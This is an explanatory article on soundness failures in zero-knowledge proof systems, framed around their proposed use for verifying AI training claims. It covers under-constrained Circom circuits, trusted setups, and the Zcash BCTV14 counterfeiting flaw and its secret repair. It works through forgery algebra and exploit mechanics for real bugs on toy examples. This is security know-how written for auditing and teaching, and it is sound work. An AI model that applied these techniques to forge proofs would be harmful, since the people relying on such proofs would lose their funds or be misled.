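# Soundness failures in zero-knowledge proof systems and what they imply for verifying AI

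## What a proof establishes and where soundness can fail

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The idea began in complexity theory in the 1980s and has become working software over the last decade. Blockchains use these proofs to hide payments or to check large batches of transactions with little computation, and identity systems use them to confirm that someone is an adult without seeing a birth date. Researchers have also proposed them for AI, so that a developer could prove to an auditor that a model came from a stated training procedure while keeping its weights secret.

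All of these uses depend on soundness, the property that even a dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Deployed systems have repeatedly turned out to lack it. ZKProof (2022), the reference document of a community effort to standardise the field, warns that a scheme with a valid security proof can still fail because of code bugs, subverted parameters or a compromise during deployment.

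### Statements and witnesses

A zero-knowledge proof involves a public input, which both sides see and which fixes the statement being proved, and a witness, which only the prover holds. One of ZKProof's examples is the claim that a certain chessboard position can arise in a legal game. The position is public, and the witness is a sequence of legal moves that leads to it. Anyone who saw the moves could replay them and check the claim. A zero-knowledge proof gives the same assurance while keeping the moves hidden. For a proof that an answer came from a particular AI model, the public inputs would be the question, the answer and a commitment to the model's weights (a short fingerprint that fixes them without disclosing them), and the witness would contain the weights.

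Authors differ on how much the word "witness" covers. *Proof systems*, a chapter in the documentation of the cryptocurrency Zcash, uses it for everything the prover supplies, including the private inputs and the intermediate values of the calculation. This wider sense is more useful here because a dishonest prover can tamper with any of those values.

Completeness, the property that users notice, means that an honest prover's proof of a true statement passes. ZKProof defines soundness with a game. A setup algorithm produces the parameters. The attacker studies them, picks a statement, and sends the verifier whatever messages it likes. The attacker wins if the statement is false and the verifier accepts it, and the system is sound if no efficient attacker has a significant chance of winning. Katz's lecture course *ZK Proofs* sets that chance at no more than 2^−λ for every possible cheating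 prover, where λ is a security parameter. With λ = 128, the bound is about 3 in 10^39. Strictly, a "proof" is sound even against unlimited computing power, while an "argument" is sound only against realistic computing power. Most of this field deploys arguments called SNARKs, which show that a computation was done correctly and are short, non-interactive, and quick to check.

Knowledge soundness is needed when a proof must show that the prover knows a witness, not just that one exists. For example, if p is a large prime and the powers of g modulo p run through all the values from 1 to p − 1, then every public x in that range equals g^w modulo p for some exponent w. The verifier would therefore learn nothing from a proof that w exists. A proof that the prover knows w is useful because nobody has a practical way to compute such exponents on an ordinary computer when p is large, so a person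 can use w as a secret key. Cryptographers formalise knowledge soundness with an extractor, an algorithm that can observe exactly how the prover produces a proof and must then be able to compute the witness, here w. Knowledge soundness also implies soundness.

Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the witness except that it exists and that the prover knows it. The formal definition requires a simulator, a procedure that uses special access to the setup to produce proofs without any witness. No realistic observer should be able to tell these proofs from real ones. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems labeled "zk" omit this property and are designed only to make proofs short.

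### Turning a computation into equations

Proof systems work on constraints, which are polynomial equations over a finite field, rather than directly on programs. A circuit is the set of constraints that represents one computation. The integers from 0 to 96 form a small finite field if we add and multiply as usual, then keep the remainder after dividing by the prime 97. In this field, 90 + 10 = 3 and 2 · 49 = 1, so 49 acts as one half. Real systems use much larger primes, but the arithmetic works the same way.

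Suppose a programmer working modulo 97 wants the square root of 9 and writes the constraint x · x = 9. Both x = 3 and x = 94 satisfy it, since 94 equals −3 in this field (94 · 94 = 8836 = 91 · 97 + 9). The programmer didn't consider 94, and a square-root function would never return it, but the constraint accepts it. If a later step uses x as a number of coins, a prover who enters 94 can claim 94 coins instead of 3. The proof is still mathematically valid because the prover does know a number whose square is 9 in this field.

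One way to fix this is to limit the size of x by writing it as a sum of bits, b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄, and requiring b · (b − 1) = 0 for each bit. This forces every b to be 0 or 1, so x must lie between 0 and 31, which excludes 94. Using more bits can make the limit too loose. Six bits allow values up to 63, which include both 40 and 57, and both of these square to 48. Seven bits allow values up to 127, which is larger than any element of the field, so the bits of 100 also represent 3.

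Many proof systems require constraints in a standard form called the rank-1 constraint system. The variables form a vector s whose first entry is 1, and each constraint says that one weighted sum of the entries, times a second weighted sum, equals a third. The equation x · x = 9 fits this form with s = (1, x), because both factors pick out x and the right-hand side is nine times the first entry. Operations other than addition and multiplication take some ingenuity to express. *SoK*, a survey of SNARK vulnerabilities (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), uses the example "X is not zero". A circuit could check that X^(p−1) = 1, where p is the size of the field, but the number of constraints grows with the length of p. It is more efficient to let the prover supply a hint H, supposedly the inverse of X, and impose the single constraint X · H = 1. In the field of 97 elements, H = 39 satisfies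 this constraint when X = 5, but no hint works when X = 0.

Hints are convenient, but an untrusted party chooses their values. Chaliasos and colleagues use a toy circuit to show how hints work. The prover supplies a square root R of a private number X as a hint, the constraints check that R · R = X, and the circuit multiplies R by a public number C to get a public result Y. This circuit has the same two-root ambiguity as the example above, so with X = 9 and C = 2, the constraints accept both Y = 6 and Y = 91.

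A circuit is under-constrained when its constraints accept witnesses that the intended computation could never produce. *AC4* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite fault, over-constraint, as constraints so tight that they exclude necessary solutions. Loose constraints do harm only if the freedom they leave extends to the inputs and outputs. *zkFuzz* (2025), which presents a tool that compares the values a program can produce with those its constraints accept, discusses a standard circuit that returns 1 if x is zero and 0 otherwise. When x is zero, an internal helper value can be anything, but the output is still 1.

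### From source code to application

Making a proof involves several programs. A developer first writes the source code. In a specialised circuit language, the developer writes both the calculation and the constraints, and has to keep them consistent by hand. A compiler then turns the source code into a constraint system and a separate witness generator, a program that computes all the intermediate values for a given input. For the square root of 9, the witness generator computes 3 and the constraint system contains x · x = 9.

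The proof system has three algorithms. *Setup* produces a proving key and a verification key. *Prove* takes the proving key, the public input and the witness, and outputs a proof. *Verify* takes the verification key, the public input and the proof, and outputs 1 or 0. In most modern designs, the prover encodes the witness as polynomials, commits to them, and then answers random challenges about their values. This works because two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. A prover whose polynomials break the required equation therefore passes one random challenge with probability at most d/p in a field of p elements. For degree 10 in the field of 97 elements, this bound is just over a tenth, which is one reason real systems use very large fields.

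A live exchange of challenges is impractical when many strangers will check the proof later. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the exchange by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of the statement and the messages so far. This is safe as long as the hash covers everything the prover could otherwise adjust after seeing the challenge, but some implementers have left required values out of the hash.

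The verifier is then an ordinary program, or a verifier contract on a blockchain, that checks proofs and acts on the result. The application around it must also enforce rules that no proof can enforce. For example, Tornado Cash, a service for anonymous payments on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each deposit a nullifier, a one-time tag that the user publishes on withdrawal. If the contract didn't check whether a tag had appeared before, a user could withdraw the same deposit twice, with a valid proof each time.

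Kolozyan and colleagues explain that soundness depends on the constraints, the proof system and the verifier, and must hold even if the witness generator and the prover are hostile. This division surprises programmers because the witness generator usually comes from the same source file as the constraints. But it runs on the prover's machine, where a dishonest prover can edit it or replace it and supply any values they like, so a check that exists only in the witness generator gives no protection. The compiler deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because if it drops a constraint, the verifier enforces a weaker statement than the one in the source code. The compiler is therefore part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but are not themselves checked.

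A verifier who accepts a proof therefore learns only that somebody knew values that satisfy the circuit's equations for the given public inputs. Checking whether those equations capture the intended computation is left to people who read the circuit.

### Trusted setups

Some proof systems also depend on a trusted setup, a one-time generation of parameters from secret randomness. Anyone who holds the secret can forge proofs. In the common "powers of tau" form, the parameters are the values g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³) and so on for a secret number τ. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau note in *SoK*, a survey of such setups, that nobody can in general prove that τ was deleted, since digital data can always be copied. Projects therefore run ceremonies in which each participant contributes a share and τ is the product of all the shares, so one honest participant who deletes their share is enough to keep anyone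 from learning τ. Groth16, a widely used system with very short proofs, needs a new setup for every circuit. Universal setups serve any circuit up to a size limit, and transparent systems use no secret but have larger proofs or slower verification. Outsiders can check that the parameters are well formed, but this check cannot show that nobody kept τ. It can also be slow. Baghery (2025), in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau*, cites an estimate of 55 minutes to verify a single update for a circuit with about two million multiplications, a check that individual users do not run.

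### Hand-written circuits and zkVMs

Writing constraints by hand is laborious, and every change to the program means a change to the circuit. A zkVM is a proof system that avoids this by using a fixed circuit to check the execution of any program written for a given processor instruction set. The developer writes ordinary code in a language such as Rust and compiles it. An emulator then runs the compiled program and records every instruction in a trace, and the constraints check that each step of the trace follows the processor's rules. The circuit has separate blocks for functions such as addition and memory, and further arguments tie the blocks together so that a value read from memory equals the value last written there. Common operations that take a lot of computation to prove, such as hashing, often get dedicated circuits.

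When an application uses a zkVM, the zkVM's developers write the constraints, so they, rather than the application developer, can forget one. A missing constraint in the multiplication block affects every program that multiplies, in every application built on that zkVM. Hand-written circuits spread mistakes over many small targets, whereas a zkVM concentrates them in one large target, which attracts more auditors but also gives an attacker more to gain. Hand-written circuits are still faster for many tasks, so both approaches are in use.

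### Why ordinary testing misses soundness bugs

If the square-root circuit were deployed as it stands, honest users would run the supplied witness generator, which produces 3, and their proofs would verify. A test suite that checked a thousand answers against a calculator would find no errors. The value 94 would never appear, because no honest program produces it. A completeness bug gets noticed sooner, because some user with a valid input gets an error and complains.

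Testing a circuit with bad inputs can miss a soundness bug. *zkFuzz* describes a real circuit whose author tried to use an assertion to ensure that one amount exceeded another. The assertion stopped the witness generator when the check failed, but it added no equation to the constraint system. A tester who entered forbidden amounts would have seen the witness generator reject them and concluded that the check worked, but a dishonest prover would have avoided the check by skipping the witness generator. The zkFuzz tool found the previously undetected bug, and the developers confirmed it.

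More sophisticated functional tests also fail to detect a missing constraint. Metamorphic testing, a standard technique, runs two versions of a program that should agree, such as a % (b + c) and a % ((c + 0) + b), where % gives the remainder of a division, and looks for differences. A missing constraint produces no difference, because both versions run honestly and give the right answer. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) therefore simulates a dishonest prover. It runs such a pair of programs once on a zkVM, records which instructions were executed, and runs the pair again with a fault injected into one of those instructions, leaving the verifier unchanged. In a test of RISC Zero, an audited zkVM already in production, the honest calculation was 7 % 5, which is 2. The fault replaced the divisor with the dividend, so the machine computed 7 % 7. The verifier accepted the proof,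 and after trimming the program the researchers had a valid RISC Zero proof that 7 % 5 = 0.

A forged proof also looks normal afterwards. If the circuit is under-constrained, the forger's witness satisfies every equation, so the forger can run the standard proving software on it. Zero knowledge then hides which witness was used. A forger who holds the secret from a trusted setup can act as the simulator in the definition of zero knowledge, producing proofs that no realistic observer can tell from real ones. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues found no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system, but cautioned that attacks can be especially hard to detect in privacy-preserving applications. The lack of known attacks on such applications is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred. A flaw in Orchard, Zcash's largest pool of hidden coins, existed for years before anyone reported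 it.

A soundness failure matters more when outsiders have no other way to check the result. If the transactions behind a proof are public, anyone can rerun them and see whether the claimed result is correct. Outsiders can't rerun a hidden payment, or a training run whose data and weights are secret, so the proof may be the only evidence they have.

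## The Zcash counterfeiting flaw in a published proving system (2018–2019)

Zcash launched in 2016 with a pool of hidden coins called Sprout. The only evidence that a hidden payment creates no new money is the proof attached to it. Until October 2018 those proofs used BCTV14, a published proof system named after Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza and the year 2014. BCTV14 was unsound, and anyone who noticed the flaw and had a copy of one particular file could have minted coins without limit.

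Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, found the flaw on 1 March 2018 at a conference in Curaçao. He was due to speak the next day about the ceremony that had produced Zcash's parameters, and he spotted the mistake while tidying up his presentation, according to *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019). The company, now called the Electric Coin Company, disclosed the flaw eleven months later under the catalogue number CVE-2019-7167.

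### The extra elements

BCTV14 is a variant of Pinocchio, a SNARK from 2013, and needs a new trusted setup for every circuit. The setup generates secret numbers and publishes values computed from them, but only in encoded form. The encoding of a number v, written [v], is a point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two encodings, since [u] + [v] = [u + v], and can multiply an encoding by a number they know, but nobody can practically recover v from [v]. A pairing, which is a function on pairs of these points, lets the verifier check one multiplication between encoded numbers.

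Let x₁, …, xₙ be the public inputs. The circuit's other variables belong to the witness. For each variable i, the circuit determines a polynomial aᵢ that records where the variable appears in the first factor of the constraints. (Polynomials bᵢ and cᵢ do the same for the second factor and the right-hand side.) The setup chooses a secret point τ and secret multipliers ρ and α. The verifier then computes a sum from the public inputs:

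PI(x) = [ρa₀(τ)] + x₁[ρa₁(τ)] + … + xₙ[ρaₙ(τ)]

The prover sends π, the matching sum over the private variables (omitting here the random terms that provide zero knowledge). The constraint checks use the public inputs only through the total PI(x) + π. A prover who could put anything into π could therefore cancel the true public input and substitute another.

To prevent this, the prover must also send a second value π′, and the verifier uses a pairing to check that

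π′ = α · π

Nobody knows α, so the prover cannot simply multiply by it. Pinocchio's setup instead publishes [αρaᵢ(τ)] for each private variable, and the prover combines these with the same weights as in π. Cryptographers assume that there is no other practical way to produce a matching pair. Since Pinocchio publishes no such element for the public inputs, the prover cannot slip them into π. BCTV14 published those as well:

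[αρaᵢ(τ)] for i = 0, …, n

Neither an honest prover nor the verifier ever uses these elements. Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, showed that they let a forger take a valid proof for one public input and turn it into an accepted proof for any other. *The infinite inflation glitch*, a write-up on the Vac research forum, works through the algebra. To move a proof from public input x to public input y, the forger replaces π and π′ with

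π* = π + Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)[ρaᵢ(τ)]

π*′ = π′ + Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)[αρaᵢ(τ)]

where both sums run over the public inputs. The first change makes PI(y) + π* equal to PI(x) + π, so the constraint checks get the same total as before. The second change uses the extra elements to keep π*′ equal to α · π*. The other six parts of the proof stay as they were, and the verifier accepts every time.

As a small example, suppose that arithmetic is modulo 97, with the encoding left out, that α = 5, and that one public input has the element 7, so its extra element is 5 · 7 = 35. In a valid proof, this input equals 4, π is 20, and π′ is 5 · 20 = 100 ≡ 3. The input contributes 4 · 7 = 28, so the total is 48. The forger wants to claim that the input equals 1, which would contribute only 7, so they add the missing 3 · 7 = 21 to π. This gives π* = 41 and keeps the total at 48. The verifier now requires a partner of 5 · 41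 = 205 ≡ 11. The forger can compute it without knowing α by adding 3 · 35 = 105 to the old π′, since 3 + 105 = 108 ≡ 11. In *ZKHack I Puzzle*, s3v3ru5 runs the same attack in code on a small system that checks whether 4x = y, turning a proof that 4 · 1 = 4 into a proof that 4 · 1 = 1.

A forger who can switch a proof's public input can counterfeit money. Anyone spending a hidden coin has to prove that it belongs to the set of coins already on the blockchain, and a short fingerprint of that set is one of the public inputs. A forger could invent a set containing a coin worth a million ZEC (Zcash's unit of currency), create a valid proof that they own that coin, and then replace the invented set's fingerprint with the real set's. Chaliasos and colleagues identify such false membership proofs as the route to counterfeit coins.

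### Why reviewers missed it

BCTV14 never had a full security proof of its own. Its security argument relied on the proof for Pinocchio and the similarity between the two systems. Peer review gave little protection either, because the protocol appeared only in a longer technical report, not in the version of the paper that USENIX Security reviewed and published.

Bryan Parno, one of Pinocchio's designers, had already found a different error in that report in 2015. The variant saved the verifier work by letting the prover compute the public inputs' share of the b and c sums, so the verifier handled only the a sum. A lemma in the report stated that this was safe as long as the polynomials aᵢ for the public inputs were non-zero and all different. In *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, Parno pointed out that the lemma had no proof and was false. The polynomials have to be linearly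 independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless every weight is zero.

Parno's counterexample is a circuit that takes three inputs, c₁, c₂ and c₃, and multiplies c₁ · c₂ by c₁ · c₃. With inputs 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20. In this circuit, the polynomials for c₂ and c₃ are 3 and 4 times the same polynomial, so the verifier's sum depends on those inputs only through 3c₂ + 4c₃. This equals 46 for inputs 1, 2 and 10, and also for inputs 1, 10 and 4. A cheating prover could therefore reuse the first proof to claim that the second set of inputs gives 20, when the correct answer is 40. Parno confirmed that libsnark, the library that implemented BCTV14, accepted this false claim after he turned off an optimisation that swaps two sets of polynomials. With the optimisation on, libsnark accepted a different false claim.

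This error needed no extra elements. *A Bug in libsnark* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patch that makes the polynomials independent by adding one dummy constraint per public input, plus one more. For the Zcash design, the patch increased the number of constraints by 0.00022%. Zcash had not launched, so no users were at risk, and the paper presents the episode as scientific scrutiny working as it should.

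But the second flaw was already visible in Parno's note, which shows Pinocchio and the variant side by side. Pinocchio publishes α elements only for the private variables, while the variant publishes them for all variables. The variant needed the extra elements for the b and c polynomials, because its prover had to compute those sums in full. The extra elements for the a polynomials served no purpose and made the system unsound. Parno was analyzing the false lemma and did not mention them.

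The Zcash team also missed the flaw when it tried to write a security proof for BCTV14 in a 2017 paper on the ceremony, the same paper that Gabizon was about to present in Curaçao. In *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, Fuchsbauer (2017) studied how to keep such proofs private even after a malicious setup. His adaptation of BCTV14 inherited the flaw and passed peer review at a cryptography conference before he corrected it.

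The software also made the flaw harder to see. The libsnark library left the unused elements out of its parameter files, so the files that Zcash users downloaded were harmless. An auditor who read only libsnark would have found nothing wrong with the parameters it generated. The ceremony software followed the paper more closely. It computed the unused elements and recorded them in its transcript, which the company published shortly after launch. Other implementations, including an early version of the popular library snarkjs, also included the dangerous elements.

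Gabizon's 2019 paper finally gave a security proof for the scheme without the extra elements. The proof holds in the generic group model, which assumes that an attacker can combine encoded values only through the group's operations. It also requires the circuit's polynomials to satisfy a condition from linear algebra.

### A secret repair

Gabizon told his colleague Sean Bowe the same night, and Bowe confirmed the flaw. They then briefed the chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, and his brother Nathan, the chief technology officer. As far as the company knows, nobody else learned of the problem for the next eight months.

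A forger needed the extra elements, which only the transcript contained, so Nathan Wilcox first deleted it from public view. The company maintained a cover story that it had lost the file by accident. People who had already downloaded the transcript still had copies, but the company believed there were few of them. For the permanent fix, Gabizon proposed an emergency upgrade to new parameters. Bowe proposed hiding the repair inside Sapling, an already planned upgrade, by moving Sprout to Groth16, a proof system with several independent security proofs. An emergency upgrade would have fixed the flaw sooner but revealed that something was wrong. The group chose Bowe's plan, and Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018.

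Three weeks later, Bowe rebuilt the transcript from DVDs the ceremony's participants had kept and put it back online. For more than eight months, outsiders had been unable to check the ceremony that produced Sprout's parameters, and the company had given them a false reason. A cover story about a trusted setup's records strains the trust the setup depends on, even when it is meant to protect users.

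Other cryptocurrencies had copied Zcash's code and parameters. On 13 November the company warned two of them, Horizen and Komodo, which together with Zcash held more than two thirds of the money at risk. It told them to switch to Groth16 but did not say what the flaw was, and later refused when Horizen asked for details ahead of publication. The founding scientists of Zcash who had written BCTV14 heard about the problem only in January 2019.

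The company published everything on 5 February 2019, while some smaller projects were still vulnerable. Hackett reports that Bitcoin Private, whose coins were worth $18 million at the time, was apparently one of them. Bowe told him that the company saw no responsible way to warn that project, citing a controversy over coins that someone there seemed to have created in secret. Zooko Wilcox said that the company had wanted to protect most of the exposed money before telling anyone else. Each warning would have added a potential attacker, because anyone who understood the flaw could have exploited it anonymously. This approach left users of the unwarned projects at risk, because they learned of the danger at the same time as potential thieves.

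### The turnstile and the end of Sprout

Nobody knows for certain whether anyone forged Sprout coins before the repair. The Electric Coin Company argued that few people had the skill to find the flaw and that many experts had missed it. That makes an attack less likely, but one capable person would have been enough, and Gabizon found the flaw without looking for it. *The infinite inflation glitch* also considers an attack unlikely, but warns that a system is not secure just because attacking it takes a high level of expertise.

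The company also searched the blockchain for a trace that an attack might have left and found none, but this search would not have caught every forgery. The attack leaves six of the eight parts of a proof unchanged, so a forger who altered a proof already on the blockchain would have left an obvious match unless they had disguised it, but one who made a fresh valid proof in private and published only the altered version would have left no such match.

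The strongest evidence comes from a public count. Payments inside Sprout are hidden, but the amounts that enter and leave the pool are visible, so anyone can subtract the withdrawals from the deposits. A negative result would mean that more coins had come out than gone in, so some must have been forged. A turnstile enforces this limit by rejecting any withdrawal that would take the balance below zero. The company reported in 2019 that Sprout's balance was still positive.

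A positive balance doesn't rule out forgery. Suppose honest users deposit 100 coins, and a forger creates 30 more and withdraws them. The pool's recorded balance falls to 70, as it would if honest users had withdrawn 30. The honest users still hold 100 coins in the pool, but the turnstile will let only 70 out. This protects people outside the pool by keeping the number of coins in circulation there within the legitimate supply. The last users to withdraw bear the loss. If the owners of those last coins have lost their keys or never try to withdraw, nobody discovers the theft.

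Forged coins that stay in the pool do not affect the count. In the forum thread *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, one participant imagined five million forged ZEC held at a hidden address. The turnstile could not reveal them, though it would limit withdrawals to the pool's remaining balance. The forger could also pay another Sprout user with the coins, and that person might then be unable to withdraw them. The same limits apply to Zcash's newer Orchard pool, whose soundness flaw became known in 2026.

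Sprout closed on 5 November 2026, when an upgrade called NU7 disallowed the only transaction format the pool could use. The Block reported that about 12,224 ZEC, worth roughly $15 million at that week's price, remained there and can no longer be spent. The balance was still positive, so total withdrawals never exceeded total deposits. But if a forger had taken out 1,000 coins years earlier, honest owners would have held 13,224 ZEC in a pool that could pay out only 12,224, and the public count would have looked the same. Only withdrawals large enough to empty the pool could have exposed the shortfall, and the closure made those impossible.

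## Missing constraints in hand-written circuits (2019–2022)

The BCTV14 flaw was in the proof system, a layer below the code that application developers write. In October 2019, a researcher found an equally damaging mistake in one line of circuit code, and auditors found similar ones over the next few years. Many were in code written in Circom, a specialised circuit language.

### Computing a value and constraining it

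Circom has separate operators for computing a value and for constraining it. With `x <-- e`, the witness generator computes the expression `e` and stores the result in `x`. Writing `a === b` adds an equation to the constraint system, and `x <== e` does both. A dishonest prover can change a value set with `<--` to any other value the equations allow.

Developers still need `<--` for divisions and comparisons, which the compiler cannot turn directly into a constraint because a rank-1 constraint allows only one multiplication. They compute the answer with `<--` and add an equation that only the right answer satisfies. To divide a by b, they write `c <-- a / b` and then `c * b === a`. If a and b are both 0, every c satisfies this equation, so the circuit must also rule out b = 0.

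Circom's standard library, circomlib, uses the same technique to test whether a number is zero. Tang, Shi and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Vulnerability Analysis and Security Auditing*, reproduce the code:

```
inv <-- in != 0 ? 1/in : 0;
out <== -in*inv + 1;
in*out === 0;
```

The output should be 1 if the input is zero and 0 otherwise. In the field of 97 elements, an honest prover with in = 5 supplies inv = 39, the inverse of 5. This gives out = 1 − 1 = 0, and the last line holds because 5 · 0 = 0. When in = 0, out = 1 for any inv.

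If the developer forgets the last line, honest users still get the right answers, but a dishonest prover can set inv = 0 when in = 5. Then out = 1 − 5 · 0 = 1, and the circuit certifies that 5 is zero. The last line prevents this because 5 · 1 = 5, not 0. It forces out to be 0 for any non-zero input, and when in = 5, the line above it then leaves 39 as the only possible value of inv. Without the last line, any circuit that compares two numbers by testing whether their difference is zero would let a prover claim that unequal numbers are equal.

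### The Tornado Cash hash

Tornado Cash keeps its deposits in a Merkle tree, which hashes the deposits in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To withdraw money, a user proves that they know the secrets behind a deposit and that a chain of hashes leads from it to the public root.

The service computed these hashes with MiMC, a hash function from circomlib. 0xPARC's *ZK Bug Tracker*, a community list of such flaws, credits Kobi Gurkan with finding that the MiMC circuit never constrained its output. Leaving out the array indices, the faulty line and its replacement were:

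```
outs = S.xL_out;      // before
outs <== S.xL_out;    // after
```

*It pays to be Circomspect* (Trail of Bits, 2022) explains that the Circom compiler of the time treated `=` like `<--`. The witness generator therefore computed the correct hash, but no constraint forced the output to equal it. A thief could make up a deposit, compute the hashes up the tree, and substitute the real root for the final one. The proof would verify, and the contract would pay out someone else's money. Today's compiler rejects the faulty line.

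The Tornado Cash team used the bug to drain its own contract before anyone else could, then fixed the circuit by adding two characters and moved its users' money to a new version. zkSecurity, an auditing firm, later cited the bug as an example of a simple flaw, to counter the common impression that such code is too hard for thieves to exploit.

### Numbers that wrap around

Finite fields have no negative numbers, so a circuit that tracks balances can record an overdraft as a large positive balance. Suppose a user with 3 coins spends 5, and the circuit computes the new balance modulo 97. The new balance is 3 − 5 = −2, which the field represents as 95. The developer can prevent this by requiring the new balance to fit in four bits, which limits it to at most 15.

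This check isn't enough if the user can choose any payment. A payment of 90 leaves 3 − 90 = −87, which becomes 10 and fits in four bits. The payment therefore needs a range check too. If the old balance and the payment are both at most 15, a negative result becomes a number between 82 and 96, and the check on the new balance rejects it.

Circomlib's comparison template, `LessThan(n)`, relies on similar arithmetic. To test whether a is less than b, it computes a + 2^n − b, splits the result into n + 1 bits, and reads the top bit. With n = 4, comparing 3 with 5 gives 14, whose top bit is 0, so 3 is smaller. Comparing 5 with 3 gives 18, whose top bit is 1. The method is reliable when both numbers fit in n bits, but the template doesn't check that they do.

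Trail of Bits (2023) describes an example withdrawal circuit that uses `LessThan(64)` to check that the amount is less than the balance plus one. A user with no money requests p − 1 tokens, where p is the size of the field. The template computes 2^64 + (p − 1) − 1, which is 2^64 − 2 modulo p. The top bit is 0, so the circuit approves the withdrawal. The same thing happens in the field of 97 elements with n = 4, where a withdrawal of 96 from an empty account gives 96 + 16 − 1 = 111, which reduces to 14.

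Dark Forest, an online strategy game, ran into this problem in 2020. Players keep their positions secret and publish only a hash of the coordinates. A new player has to prove that their home planet lies within a radius r of the centre, so the circuit checks that x² + y² < r². The developers realised that the squares could wrap around and let someone start far outside the map. For example, with arithmetic modulo 97 and r = 5, the point (10, 0) passes because 10² = 100 wraps to 3, which is less than 25.

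To stop this, the developers added a template called `RangeProof`, which was supposed to keep each coordinate within 2^32 of zero. It called `LessThan` twice but never limited the size of the numbers it passed to it. Daira Hopwood, a cryptographer, pointed this out, and the developers fixed it. Zokyo's *Dark Forest v0.3* describes the fix as constraining the bit lengths of the inputs.

According to 0xPARC's list, an attacker could get an out-of-range number through `RangeProof`. Whether that was possible depends on the version of `LessThan`. In the version that Tang and colleagues print, the bit decomposition itself limits the difference between the two numbers being compared. The first call to `LessThan` then forces max + x to lie between 0 and 2^n, where max is the limit on a coordinate x, and the second does the same for max − x. For sensible choices of max and n, both can hold only if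 x is within range. But 0KIMS's *CircomLib* (2018), the library's code repository, records a change labelled "fix LessThan and adds assert", so an earlier version may have limited the difference less strictly. Either way, relying on `LessThan` outside its stated limits was a mistake.

### A comparison whose result nobody checked

The circom-pairing library verifies digital signatures that use the elliptic curve BLS12-381. Succinct Labs planned to use the library in a bridge, a service that connects separate blockchains, and hired Veridise to audit it. Coordinates on BLS12-381 need 381 bits, but Circom's usual field holds only 254, so the library splits each coordinate across several smaller registers.

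Verifying a signature took several million constraints, and to save some, the library left input checks out of its core templates, including the check that every coordinate is below the curve's prime q. The outermost circuit, `CoreVerifyPubkeyG1`, had to enforce this bound, and it ran a comparison template called `BigLessThan` on ten numbers. Each comparison output 1 if the number was below q and 0 otherwise, but the circuit never required any of those outputs to be 1. If a prover entered a coordinate above q, the comparison correctly produced 0, and the proof still verified.

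The repair added up the ten results and required the total to be ten:

```
r += lt[i].out;    // repeated for all ten comparisons
r === 10;
```

Each result is either 0 or 1, so the total reaches ten only if every comparison succeeds. Veridise classed the bug as critical and said attackers might be able to use it to forge signatures. Veridise based this on the assumptions the core templates make and did not construct a forgery in its write-up, so it is unclear how hard an attack would be in practice.

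An unused output isn't always a bug. zkSecurity's *Common Circom Pitfalls and How to Dodge Them* gives the example of `Num2Bits(n)`, the template that splits a number into n bits. If the number doesn't fit in n bits, the template's equations have no solution, so a developer who only wants a range check can ignore the bits. A comparison template, however, can validly output either true or false, so the surrounding circuit must constrain that output to the required value.

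### Why developers leave constraints out

0xPARC lists the Dark Forest bug under four overlapping categories, so the categories are a poor guide to what went wrong. Asking where the developer's reasoning failed is more useful, because that determines what a reviewer has to look for.

The Tornado Cash bug was an assignment without a constraint. A reviewer can look for such bugs by checking which equation constrains each value assigned with `<--`. This check misses a missing constraint on a private input, because the prover supplies the input and no assignment appears in the code. Aztec 2.0, a system for private payments, had such a bug. It computed a coin's nullifier from the coin's position in a Merkle tree. The developers assumed that the position was a 32-bit number, but the circuit didn't enforce this. A user could add 2^32 to the position, leaving the last 32 bits unchanged, and get a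 different nullifier for the same coin. With each new nullifier, the user could spend the coin again.

Bit lengths can be mismatched because a circuit's range checks are the wrong size or because a template set for one size receives numbers of another. The 64 in `LessThan(64)` looks like a limit on the inputs, so a developer can easily assume that the template enforces it. Reading only the calling circuit won't reveal the mistake.

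Unsafe reuse is a broader version of this problem. Veridise (2022) audited circom-bigint, a library for large integers, and found that the documentation for some templates didn't state the assumptions they made about inputs and outputs. It warned that developers who misused these templates could introduce critical bugs. One template in the related circom-ecdsa code, `BigMod`, divided one large integer by another and checked the size of the quotient but not the remainder, so other circuits could receive a remainder in a form they weren't designed to handle. The severity depended on the program that used the template.

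Sometimes the constraints are all present but describe the wrong rule. Sigma Prime illustrates this with a deliberately faulty circuit for the logical OR of two bits, which requires x + y = z. This works except when both bits are 1, where it gives 2 instead of 1. The correct equation is x + y − x · y = z.

Real examples are harder to spot. StealthDrop, a tool for handing out free tokens anonymously, used a digital signature as the nullifier for each claim. The circuit correctly checked that the signature was valid, but the signature scheme lets a person create many valid signatures for the same message. Each one counted as a new nullifier, so users could claim repeatedly. The developers had wanted to keep private keys out of the circuit, but the fix required them because the circuit had to check how the user created the signature.

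MACI 1.0, a voting system, ran its checks on each vote in the wrong order. A coordinator counts encrypted votes and proves that the count is correct. To process a vote, the circuit needs the voter's public key, and the coordinator chose which key to supply with each vote. A vote paired with the wrong key looked invalid. The circuit checked that the key matched the voter's position in the register, but this check had no effect once a vote had been marked invalid. A dishonest coordinator could therefore discard any vote and still produce a valid proof. The fix was to match each vote to its voter before running the other checks.

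### The same mistakes in other languages

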